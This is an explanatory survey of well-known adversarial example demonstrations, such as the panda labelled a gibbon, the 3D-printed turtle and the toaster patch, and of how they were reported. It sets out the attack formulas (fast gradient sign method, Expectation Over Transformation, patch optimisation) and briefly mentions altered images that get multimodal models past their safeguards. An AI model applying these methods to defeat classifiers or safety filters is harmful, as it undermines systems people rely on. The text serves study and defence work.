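# Famous adversarial example demonstrations and their use in public and policy debate about AI

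## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are images, such as a photograph of a panda that a program labels as a gibbon, or a stop sign with a few stickers on it that a program labels as a speed limit sign. Researchers made them in the 2010s, mostly to study how image-recognition software works and where it fails. The images then reached a much wider audience than the papers did, through newspapers, government reports and arguments about whether machines understand anything. Readers need some knowledge of the software and of what the experimenters measured to judge how the images were used in these settings.

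### From pixels to a percentage

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. An image *classifier* is a model that takes these numbers and assigns the whole image one label from a fixed list. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Dhruv Batra works through a small example with an image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three possible labels, cat, dog and ship. Each label has four weights, one per pixel. To score a label, the classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant. For "dog" the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, which gives a score of 437.9. "Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" about 61, so the classifier outputs "dog", the label with the highest score.

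A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, but its last layer still produces one score per label. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over a large collection of labelled images to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the correct label scores badly.

Raw scores are hard to read, so a function called softmax converts them into percentages. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which makes every number positive. It then divides each result by the total, which makes them add up to 100%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. A course page from Calvin University compares this to turning players' skill ratings into their chances of winning.

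Papers and news stories report the percentage for the top label as the model's "confidence". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the paper behind the panda picture, the classifier labels the untouched photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. This means that "panda" took 57.7% of the total and the other labels on the list shared the remaining 42.3%, not that the classifier is right about such pictures 57.7% of the time. The shares have to add up to 100% for any input, so the percentage doesn't allow for the possibility that the picture shows something missing from the list. Batra's toy classifier, with four pixels and weights picked for teaching, would give "dog" a confidence that rounds to 100%.

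A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that networks of the panda's era were often poorly calibrated. An old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer one was more accurate but far more confident than its accuracy justified. The paper attributes this partly to training, which can still lower the loss by raising confidence after a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models instead tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of pictures. An unchecked model's confidence could therefore be too high or too low. These checks also use ordinary pictures, whereas an attacker can deliberately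 seek high confidence, and a high figure on the resulting adversarial example may show little more than how hard the attacker pushed for it.

### Which way to nudge each pixel

Most of the famous attacks rely on the *gradient*. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether the loss would rise or fall, and by how much, if that pixel became slightly brighter.

This can be worked out by hand in Batra's example. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to answer "cat" instead of "dog". The first pixel has a weight of 0.2 for cat and 1.5 for dog, so each unit of extra brightness widens dog's lead by 1.3, and the attacker should darken it. The fourth pixel has a weight of 2.0 for cat and 0 for dog, so the attacker should brighten it. By the same comparison, the attacker should darken the other two. With only four pixels, the changes would have to be enormous, but a photograph has many thousands of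 pixels, and small changes in the right directions add up.

In a deep network, the right direction to change each pixel depends on the rest of the image, but software can compute it quickly using the same method as training. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda picture, makes this change to the pixels in a single step. The change to the ordinary input is called the *perturbation*.

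A perturbation is adversarial if someone designed it to cause an error, whether or not people can see it. Stickers and printed patches, for example, are in plain view. Many early papers on images required the perturbation to be invisible to people, and news stories often present this as the defining feature.

### The terms of an attack

How much an attack matters depends on who could carry it out. A *threat model* is a description of who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want. For example, the attacker might be a spammer who can rewrite an e-mail but has never seen the filter's code, or a researcher with a complete copy of the model being attacked.

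Attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker wants a particular error or will accept any error. A *targeted attack* is meant to produce one chosen wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. An *untargeted attack* is easier because it succeeds if the answer is anything other than "stop sign". The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect, so it means little unless the reader knows which effect the experimenters intended. Some older security papers use "targeted" differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reserves the word for attacks on particular users or inputs, and calls an attack with a chosen wrong answer "error-specific".

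An attacker may know everything about a model or very little. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, as when someone downloads a public model and computes its gradients. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks that knowledge, as when someone sends pictures to a company's online labelling service and sees only the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes white-box tests as a way to examine the worst case and black-box attacks as more practical. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, for example that a network that tells animals apart must have been trained on pictures of animals.

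An adversarial example made against one model tends to work on others, a property called *transfer*. An attacker who cannot see inside a company's classifier (a "black box") can therefore train a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it, and submit them to the company's classifier.

A *digital attack* changes the image file that the model receives, for example by altering pixel values in a saved photograph. A *physical attack* changes the object that a camera films, for example by putting tape on a real sign. Physical attacks are harder because the perturbation has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera.

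The kind of model matters too. A classifier given a close-up of a sign returns only a label, such as "stop sign". An *object detector* given a whole street scene locates and labels each object. Vassilev and colleagues call detectors the more challenging target, because the attacker has to cause errors in many candidate boxes of different sizes at once. Much of the later dispute over the stickered stop sign is about which of the two a car uses.

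### From spam to ostriches

The first adversarial examples in this line of research were e-mails. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied how spammers were already evading filters. The standard filters of the time treated each word as evidence for or against spam and added up the evidence, so spammers inserted innocent words until the total favored letting the message through. The paper worked out the spammer's best strategy mathematically. The spammer should find the changes that get a message past the filter with the least loss to the spammer, and make them only if the benefit of getting through outweighs that loss, since a message rewritten so heavily that it no longer sells anything is useless to its sender. The researchers then built a filter that anticipated this strategy.

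Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that a spammer knows the filter completely. Their attacker could only submit messages and see whether the filter blocked them. One of their procedures starts with a blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match a message that gets through. The change that flips the filter's verdict reveals a feature that affects it. With such queries, the attacker could find a message that got past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This was a black-box attack, eight years before researchers got an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich.

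In 2006 and 2007, spammers sent large amounts of mail with the text hidden inside images. When filters began to read that text, spammers covered it with random noise. Biggio and Roli recount this history partly to complain that many later papers date the study of adversarial inputs from 2014, when the work on deep networks became known, and so rediscover things that security researchers had already worked out.

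In 2013 two groups independently found a general method, which was to follow the gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first tried it on handwritten digits, changing a "3" until a simple classifier labelled it "7". When they optimised for the error alone, the result barely resembled a 7. Their main test used malicious PDF files, which some detectors identify by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them without breaking the file is hard, so the researchers allowed only additions. Five to ten extra keywords were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse. Human perception was irrelevant in this test because the file only had to keep working as malware.

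Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a study of deep networks. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest perturbation *r* that would make the network label *x* + *r* as *l*, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), which trades off the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a value of *c* at which the label changed to *l*. This targeted, white-box, digital attack worked on every image they tried. The paper's best-known figure shows randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, next to altered copies that look identical. AlexNet, the best-known network at the time, labelled every copy "ostrich". The average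 distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than perturbations chosen to mislead a network. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Perturbations about one sixteenth as large, found by searching for changes that cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

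The evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks is weaker than its reputation. The published figures come from small networks that read digits, and for AlexNet the paper offers only a first impression that the results might be similar. Examples made against one digit network caused a 26% error rate in a second network of a different shape trained on the same images, and 6% in a third trained on different images. Random noise of the same size caused between 2% and 3%. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rates in the second and third networks rose to 98% and 43%. Transfer therefore depended heavily on what the two networks had in common and on the size of the perturbation.

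Simple linear classifiers also failed in Szegedy and colleagues' tests, so the weakness was not limited to deep learning. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* remarks that readers had often interpreted the results as a flaw specific to deep networks.

### Errors, demonstrations and incidents

In public debate, people tend to conflate errors on ordinary inputs, errors that an attacker has searched for, and incidents in which someone is harmed.

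One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit-recognition networks misread 2% of ordinary test digits and 100% of the same digits after perturbation. Neither error rate can be inferred from the other. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples might almost never occur by chance, even though one lies close to virtually every ordinary image, but they said they did not know how often they occur. A car's failure to detect a pedestrian in heavy rain is an ordinary error, which can be explained without an adversarial example.

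A *demonstration* is a failure that researchers produce to prove that it is possible under their threat model. An *incident* is harm or misuse in ordinary operation, and it may come from an ordinary error, a deliberate attack or neither. Examples of incidents are the more than 80,000 attempts to get past face checks that the identity-checking service ID.me found in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to try to claim unemployment benefits. The same document describes several evasions of commercial malware and e-mail filters as demonstrations that led to no attacks in the wild.

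Even careful writers blur the distinction between staged demonstrations and real incidents. The introduction to that taxonomy cites well-known cases of vehicles swerving into oncoming lanes, stop signs being misread, and people in glasses being misidentified "in high-security settings", without mentioning that researchers staged them.

The demonstrations that made adversarial examples famous are the panda labelled a gibbon, the 3D-printed turtle labelled a rifle, the printed patches, and the stop sign with stickers on it. Less famous ones include clothing and makeup meant to defeat surveillance cameras, voice commands hidden in sound, and altered medical scans.

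## The panda labelled a gibbon

The panda comes from the first figure of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy at Google. The left panel is a photograph that GoogLeNet, the network that won that year's ImageNet competition, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The middle panel looks like coloured television static. The right panel looks exactly like the left one, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

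The static is the perturbation, magnified so that people can see it. The researchers multiplied it by 0.007 before adding it to the photograph, so the real change was about 140 times fainter than the one in the figure. The static isn't random, since the network's weights determine every dot. It is also labelled "nematode" (a kind of worm), with 8% confidence in the copy used in slides for a 2024 University of Southern California course. That is how GoogLeNet classifies the static alone, and the label plays no part in the attack. Copies of the figure often put a plus sign and an equals sign between the panels, which makes it look as if someone had mixed a worm into the photograph. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute joked about this ("'Panda' + 'nematode' = 'gibbon'? Unlikely.") in its 2020 summary of the paper.

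### The formula

The researchers calculated the perturbation with what they called the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the input, the photograph as a list of numbers, and *y* is its correct label, "panda". θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed. *J* is the loss, and ∇ₓ*J* is its gradient with respect to the input, with one number for each input value. The sign function reduces each of these numbers to its sign, +1 or −1. ε is the step size, 0.007 for the panda, and η is the resulting perturbation. The altered image is *x* + η.

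The method ignores the sizes of the gradient's values, even though some pixels matter much more than others, because the researchers limited the change to each pixel value to ε rather than limiting the total change. If the loss were linear, the most damaging perturbation within that limit would move every value by the full ε, however little each one mattered. A deep network isn't exactly linear, so the method only approximates the worst case. But it needs only one gradient calculation per image, while the 2013 method that produced the ostriches needed a long search for each one.

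The formula describes an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for "panda" without specifying which label should replace it. Xu, Ma and colleagues also give the targeted version in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). An attacker who wants a particular label computes the gradient of the loss for that label and moves the pixels in the opposite direction to lower it. OpenAI's explainer *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the panda's perturbation as calculated to make the network recognise a gibbon, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, nobody chose that label.

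### How 150,528 small changes add up

The picture illustrates Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Many researchers at the time suspected that the networks were too non-linear and behaved very irregularly between the images they had trained on.

Their derivation starts with a model that has only one layer, like Batra's toy classifier. Its score for a label is the weighted sum *w* · *x*. After the perturbation, the score is

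*w* · (*x* + η) = *w* · *x* + *w* · η

so the score shifts by *w* · η. To make this shift as large as possible, the attacker increases every value with a positive weight by ε and decreases every value with a negative weight by ε. Each value then adds ε times the size of its weight. With *n* input values and an average weight size of *m*, the total shift is ε·*m*·*n*. The limit on each change stays the same however large the image is, while the shift grows in proportion to the number of values.

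A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. If the average weight size is 0.01, an adversarial change of ε = 0.007 to each value shifts the weighted sum by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. With random noise of the same size, a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, so most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

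Softmax turns that gap into a large difference in confidence. If a label starts with 0.1% of the total and the other labels' scores stay the same, adding 10.5 to its score raises its share to about 97%, while adding 0.03 leaves it at 0.1%. To a person, both altered images would look the same as the original.

This calculation uses a linear toy model, not GoogLeNet. The average weight of 0.01 is an illustrative assumption, and in a deep network no single weight connects a pixel to a label. The calculation shows how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't reconstruct what happened to the panda's score.

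The evidence that real networks behave in a similar way comes from the paper's experiments. The researchers tested a simple linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. When they increased ε for a deeper network, its scores changed in nearly straight lines and its wrong labels persisted over a wide range. By contrast, an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to those it was trained on, still misread 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%.

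The linear view also offers an explanation of transfer. Models trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. To test this, the researchers made adversarial digits to fool a deep network and gave them to a shallow linear one. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not account for all the errors.

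The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* repeats the experiment on one-layer classifiers, which share the flaw. It describes "a good amount of confusion among laymen" about the flaw, and gives "pictures are fun to look at" as part of the reason so many of the published results involve deep networks and photographs.

### The success rates are for digits

The panda is one photograph, and the paper gives no success rate for the attack on GoogLeNet. The paper's main figures come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attack made a maxout network (a neural network whose units each pass on the largest of several sums) misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. It made a shallow linear classifier misclassify 99.9%.

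For these tests the researchers set ε to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is ink. A change that large is plainly visible. They justified it by arguing that each pixel of a digit is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The toy model suggests why they needed such a large change. A digit image has only 784 values, so with ε = 0.007 and the same average weight, the score would shift by about 0.05. The invisible change and the 89.4% error rate come from different experiments, but a reader who sees them together, as in the Montreal summary, could easily conclude that invisible changes cause errors nine times out of ten.

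The "harnessing" in the paper's title refers to a defence, *adversarial training*. At each step of training, the researchers made new adversarial examples against the current network and trained it to minimise the average of its losses on the ordinary and altered digits. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% after the researchers enlarged the network and changed when training stopped. They valued this improvement on ordinary digits at least as much as the security.

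The 17.9% error rate is for the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. When the network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Adversarial digits made against the original network caused a 19.6% error rate in the newly trained one, which now looks like a warning because it is slightly higher than the rate for a direct attack, even though a direct attack uses the new network's own gradients. Three years later, OpenAI described a similar pattern as a sign that adversarial training partly hides the gradient from the attacker without removing the errors, and noted that attackers with more computing power could easily break the defence.

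### A change too small to save

An ordinary image file stores each colour of each pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels of brightness. According to the figure's caption, an ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of this encoding after GoogLeNet converts the file to real numbers, so each value changes by about one level.

Later accounts describe the panda's perturbation as even smaller. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), a study of human viewers that Goodfellow co-wrote, notes that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the perturbation because it is smaller than one level. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for a general technical audience, Goodfellow explains that the researchers changed the network's 32-bit inputs, and that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit image they published.

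The caption and the later remarks may differ only by rounding. If GoogLeNet's inputs ranged from −1 to 1, one pixel level would be 2/255, or about 0.0078, slightly more than the caption's 0.007. The caption doesn't give the input range, so this is a guess.

If Goodfellow's account is right, the left and right pandas in the published figure are the same picture, so readers who compare them will find no difference. Someone who cut the right-hand panda out of a slide and gave it to GoogLeNet would be giving it the ordinary photograph, apart from any damage from resizing and compression. The evidence for the attack is in the labels and percentages under the panels, because the figure cannot display the altered numbers that GoogLeNet classified.

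This does not weaken the experiment as science, but it does make it a much weaker illustration of a threat. The paper begins by arguing that a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of detail finer than one level, since a camera or a file discards such detail. A smaller change therefore supports the argument better. An attacker, however, would need a complete copy of the network to compute the gradient, and would also have to alter the numbers after the software had read the file and before the network received them. Anyone with that much access could probably just change the output. Later attacks on a more advanced network changed only the lowest bit of each pixel, which an ordinary file can store, so the limitation applies to this figure and not to adversarial examples in general.

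Elsayed and colleagues also describe the panda attack's ability to fool other networks, or the same network after geometric changes to the image, as "moderate but limited". They contrast it with later examples that researchers had optimised for many viewpoints or many networks at once. Even to people, those had begun to look a little like the objects the networks mistook them for.

### The standard picture

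A University of Toronto course was already showing the panda in its lecture slides in 2015, with a plus sign, an equals sign and rounded figures of 58% and 99%. Goodfellow's article used the same layout and noted that mistakes of this kind had "captured the public imagination".

OpenAI's explainer of February 2017 opens with the panda. In the next sentence, it calls the approach "quite robust" because adversarial examples still work after someone prints them and photographs them with a phone. The evidence is a different image, a washing machine that a classifier labels "safe", with perturbations of several brightness levels. The explainer then turns to stickers or paint on a stop sign. Each statement refers to real research, but the sequence suggests a single attack that is both invisible and robust, while the panda attack was invisible but not robust. A year later, two of the explainer's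 authors, Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, were among those who called the panda attack's reach limited.

The explainer also connected the picture to AI safety. It noted that people in that field usually worry about systems far more intelligent than humans, and argued that adversarial examples give researchers a concrete problem to work on now, because even simple algorithms already behave in ways their designers do not intend. The panda example supports that claim, but it is not evidence about what a highly capable system would try to do, because GoogLeNet only labels images and does not pursue goals.

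Other writers soon reused the picture. *When DNNs go wrong*, a blog post from four days later, reprints the panda and credits the original paper. *Adversarial example using FGSM*, the official tutorial on the method for Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow, calls it one of the most famous adversarial images. Elsayed and colleagues call it "canonical". Xu and colleagues reprint it in their survey with a one-line caption that mentions an unnoticeable perturbation but not the network or the size of the change. A radiology overview also includes it.

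Some accounts misstate the network's confidence in the original "panda" label, which was 57.7%. The blog post gives 59.7%, probably a slip. *騙過 AI 眼睛的特殊貼紙* (6r556ox, 2026), a Taiwanese writer's notes for a security exam, gives 98%. TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, a May 2026 explainer from a training organisation for data professionals, says the network had "high confidence" in the panda. These errors make the result sound more impressive than it was. GoogLeNet classified the original image correctly but with low confidence, and the perturbation made it give a wrong answer with very high confidence. The example doesn't show whether the same small perturbation would change an answer given with 98% confidence.

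Some retellings also change what was attacked, or when. The Next Web's *What is adversarial machine learning?* (2020) calls GoogLeNet a popular object detection algorithm, although in this experiment it was a classifier. TDWI dates the panda to 2013, the year of Szegedy's earlier paper. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, illustrates that paper's discovery with a school bus. In the study notes, a "hacker" puts the interference on the photograph, but the original caption describes a quick way to generate an adversarial example and mentions no attacker.

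Researchers had been studying attacks on spam filters for ten years when the panda picture appeared, but *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) credits the picture with the "birth" of research on adversarial machine learning. The picture instead started a style of presentation, and perhaps many people's interest in the subject.

*Panda or not Panda?* identifies some limits of such pictures as teaching aids. You and colleagues interviewed three learners and three teachers, then built an interactive tool for people who know some machine learning but little about attacks on it. One teacher pointed out that comparing the two images lets people look for differences but leaves it unclear why the model gets one wrong. The researchers add that a few examples can't show how an attack performs across a whole dataset or on a different model. Their tool therefore lets users set the strength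 of the attack and see how accuracy changes across a dataset and between models. The researchers found it highly effective for understanding how attacks work, but their evaluation was small, with 12 novices and 7 experts, and it doesn't establish how much people learn from the panda alone. You and Zhao's later guide for beginners, *Panda or Gibbon?* (2024), also has readers compare two models.

The picture's reuse is easy to document, but the reasons for it are guesswork. The 2013 ostrich examples came first, covered several photographs and resulted from a targeted attack, which is arguably more alarming. The panda example had a formula short enough for a slide and a percentage under each picture, and pandas are easy to recognise. OpenAI's explainer probably helped, though the Toronto slides show that teachers were using the picture before OpenAI was founded or just after. Habit must also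 play a part. You et al. chose the fast gradient sign method for their tool because instructors recommended it, and they consider it a good introduction partly because it is well known.

### Small perturbations in 2026

The one-step attack that produced the panda example is now an easy test. The Taiwanese exam notes describe it as fast but weak, and recommend a stronger method, *projected gradient descent*, for testing defences. This method takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings the image back within the limit whenever the total change exceeds it. A network that withstands the one-step attack may still fail against projected gradient descent.

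Defences have improved, but none has removed the problem. In 2026, TDWI described adversarial training as the most robust approach available. It reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and a network trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another. *Certified defences* mathematically guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer. According to TDWI, that size is often too small to matter in practice, and the certified models lose substantial accuracy.

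People now also use altered pictures to attack models other than classifiers. Small pixel changes can get some small models that take both images and text to produce harmful output, according to *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), a Florida International University news story that has a picture of a panda at the top.

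## The turtle labelled a rifle, and printed patches

The panda attack changed pixel values after the software had read the image file. Someone who alters a real object can't control the angle, distance or light in which a camera films it. The best-known attempts to deal with this, both from 2017, are a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier usually labelled "rifle" and a printed sticker that made a classifier label a banana "toaster".

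### Photographs of photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether ordinary adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs using full knowledge of Inception v3, a public Google classifier, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out each picture and gave it to the same classifier. They did not closely control the lighting or distance, but they pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, and software used codes in the page's corners to straighten each photo. Each test used 102 images.

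The one-step attack behind the panda worked best. When it changed each value by 16 of the 256 brightness levels, the classifier correctly identified 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images and 79.8% of the photographed originals. The paper's summary that about two thirds of such images fool the classifier is accurate, but the classifier also got a fifth of the photographed originals wrong. With a change of two levels, the closest in the experiment to the panda's, it correctly identified 54.5% of the adversarial images and 65.7% of the originals, a difference of only about 11 percentage points.

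The researchers also measured a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after printing and photographing. For the one-step attack it was 12.5% at 16 levels and 61.1% at two. More refined attacks were more fragile. The most damaging attack on image files took many small steps towards the label that the network considered least likely. It cut accuracy on the files to 1%, but accuracy recovered to 60% in photographs of the same images, making it the least damaging attack in print. The multi-step attacks were even more fragile when the researchers selected only images on which the attack had achieved high confidence. They suspected that very high confidence depended on fine adjustments that the camera destroyed.

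A digital attack brightens or darkens each value on one exact grid of pixels. The camera's grid doesn't line up with it, so each camera pixel mixes light from several printed pixels, and the changes partly cancel. What remains no longer matches the network's weights. In the toy calculation for the panda, this would reduce the shift in the score from 10.5 towards the 0.03 that random noise produces. Kurakin and colleagues' tests on image files fit this account. Changing the brightness or contrast, which leaves the pattern in place, undid fewer than 5% of the one-step examples, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the examples from multi-step attacks.

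*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with six images and a newer phone, and found that printing destroyed the standard perturbations. When the attack used the classifier's outputs on photographs of the printouts, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six images are too few to establish how often an unmodified attack still works after printing.

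Rotating an image defeats many adversarial attacks. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a blog post by labsix, the MIT students and graduates who made the turtle, shows a picture of a tabby cat that Inception v3 labels "guacamole". When the picture is rotated slightly, the model labels it a tabby cat again. Some researchers had concluded that adversarial examples were harmless outside the computer. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, mentions a claim that they were no concern for object detection in self-driving cars, because the view from a moving car keeps changing.

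### Averaging over many views

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues accounted for changes in view with a method called Expectation Over Transformation, which searches for one perturbation that works on average over many views ("expectation" is the mathematical term for this average).

The attacker first chooses which viewing conditions to account for. For the simulated 3D objects, the researchers included any rotation, a narrow range of camera distances, small sideways or vertical shifts, varied lighting, and plain backgrounds of different brightness. For the printed objects, they added camera noise and printer colour errors, which varied between prints.

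The software then picks a batch of 40 views at random and renders the object in each. For a fixed view, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's coloured surface (its *texture*) plus a constant, so the software can compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the texture. It adjusts the texture, but not the object's shape, to raise the average score of the target label. It then replaces some of the views in the batch and repeats the process.

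The texture *x*′ that the software is looking for is the one that maximises

E₍ₜ ∼ T₎ [ log P(target | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · ‖LAB(*t*(*x*′)) − LAB(*t*(*x*))‖₂ ]

Here *x* is the original texture, *T* is the chosen range of views, and *t* is one view drawn from it, so *t*(*x*′) is the picture the classifier receives. E is the average over views.

The first term is the logarithm of the target label's share of the total, so raising the target from 1% to 10% in one view counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100% in another. A texture that works perfectly from the front but fails from the side therefore scores badly. The second term penalises visible change. It measures the colour difference between renderings of the altered and original objects in LAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match the differences people see. λ sets the size of the penalty. Szegedy and colleagues' formula for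 the ostriches made the same trade-off for a single image.

Fooling a classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. The researchers acknowledged that some of their perturbations were noticeable, and required only that people could still recognise the original object. The perturbations are also not guaranteed to work from views outside the chosen range.

### 82 photographs out of 100

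All the tests were white-box attacks on Inception v3, with target labels picked at random.

| Test | Views of each | Labelled as the target | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | 100 random poses | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% ("rifle") | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% ("espresso") | 10% |

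The simulated objects were ten 3D models with 20 target labels each. The attack did much worse than its average on some objects. The flat images only had to withstand rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, which helps explain their higher score.

The classifier gave the turtle some other wrong label in 16% of the photographs, and the baseball in 31%. Many of these errors were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the texture clearly caused the errors. The researchers took the photographs while walking around the objects and moving them up and down, and the turtle's 82% might have been different with other angles.

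The caption under the paper's first picture describes a turtle perturbed "to classify as a rifle at every viewpoint", but a table five pages later gives the rate as 82%. labsix used the same wording in its blog post and added that the baseball "classifies as an espresso at every angle!", which was true of 59 photographs in 100. *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, a news item from the university laboratory MIT CSAIL, used the phrase "no matter what angle". So the researchers and their institution exaggerated the result before any journalist could. It would have been nearly correct to claim that the classifier failed to recognise the turtle at every angle, because it failed in 98 of 100 photographs.

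The label "rifle" happened to be good for publicity because it suggests airport security and armed police. The same paper's baseball, which was made in the same way and classified as espresso, is much less famous. The frightening error would be for a scanner to label a gun as a toy, since the reverse causes a false alarm. MIT CSAIL wrote as if the team had fooled a network "into thinking that a gun is no longer a gun", but none of the paper's ten 3D models was a weapon. The method would probably work on a model of a weapon, since it doesn't depend on the object, but the paper doesn't report testing one.

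The news item also describes a hypothetical terrorist adjusting a bomb to get it past airport screening. According to the item, there was no evidence of anyone doing such things, 3D printing was tedious and expensive, and airports use X-rays. The use of X-rays is the most basic objection, because the attack relies entirely on surface colour.

The experiment showed that an adversarial object can keep fooling a classifier while a camera moves around it, at least when the attacker has a complete copy of the classifier and the object is the main thing in the picture. The same method defeats defences that randomly shift or resize each image before classifying it, because an attacker can include those changes in the range of views the attack is designed for.

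### The toaster sticker

The turtle still had to look like a turtle, but in *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the need for disguise. Their patch is a round, brightly coloured printed pattern that anyone can see. They pointed out that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who noticed the patch might take it for art.

The demonstration starts with a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it. A classifier called VGG16 labels the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After someone puts the sticker on the table, the label changes to "toaster", with 99% confidence, even though the banana is still in plain view.

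The researchers adapted Athalye and colleagues' method. The software pastes the patch *p* into an image *x* at a random location *l*, after a random rotation and change of size *t*, and adjusts the pattern to maximise

E₍ₓ, ₜ, ₗ₎ [ log P(toaster | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) ]

where *A* is the pasting operation. This version also averages over many different scenes, so the patch cannot depend on any one background. An attacker can design it without knowing where it will end up, and strangers can download and print it. The penalty for visible change is gone. (The researchers also made disguised versions, including one with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign, by keeping the patch close to a chosen picture. These retained much of their effect.)

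Brown and colleagues believed that the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things. Training on such pictures teaches the network to find the most prominent item, and the optimised pattern produces a stronger response than any real object. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a very high score for "toaster" leaves almost no probability for "banana". On this account the patch outscores the banana rather than making it look like a toaster. The researchers therefore expected that an object detector, which can label several things at once, would find a toaster where the sticker was and still find the banana. That prediction limits what the demonstration implies for cameras in cars or on streets, which mostly feed detectors. Later researchers designed patches specifically against detectors and put them on clothing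 and vehicles.

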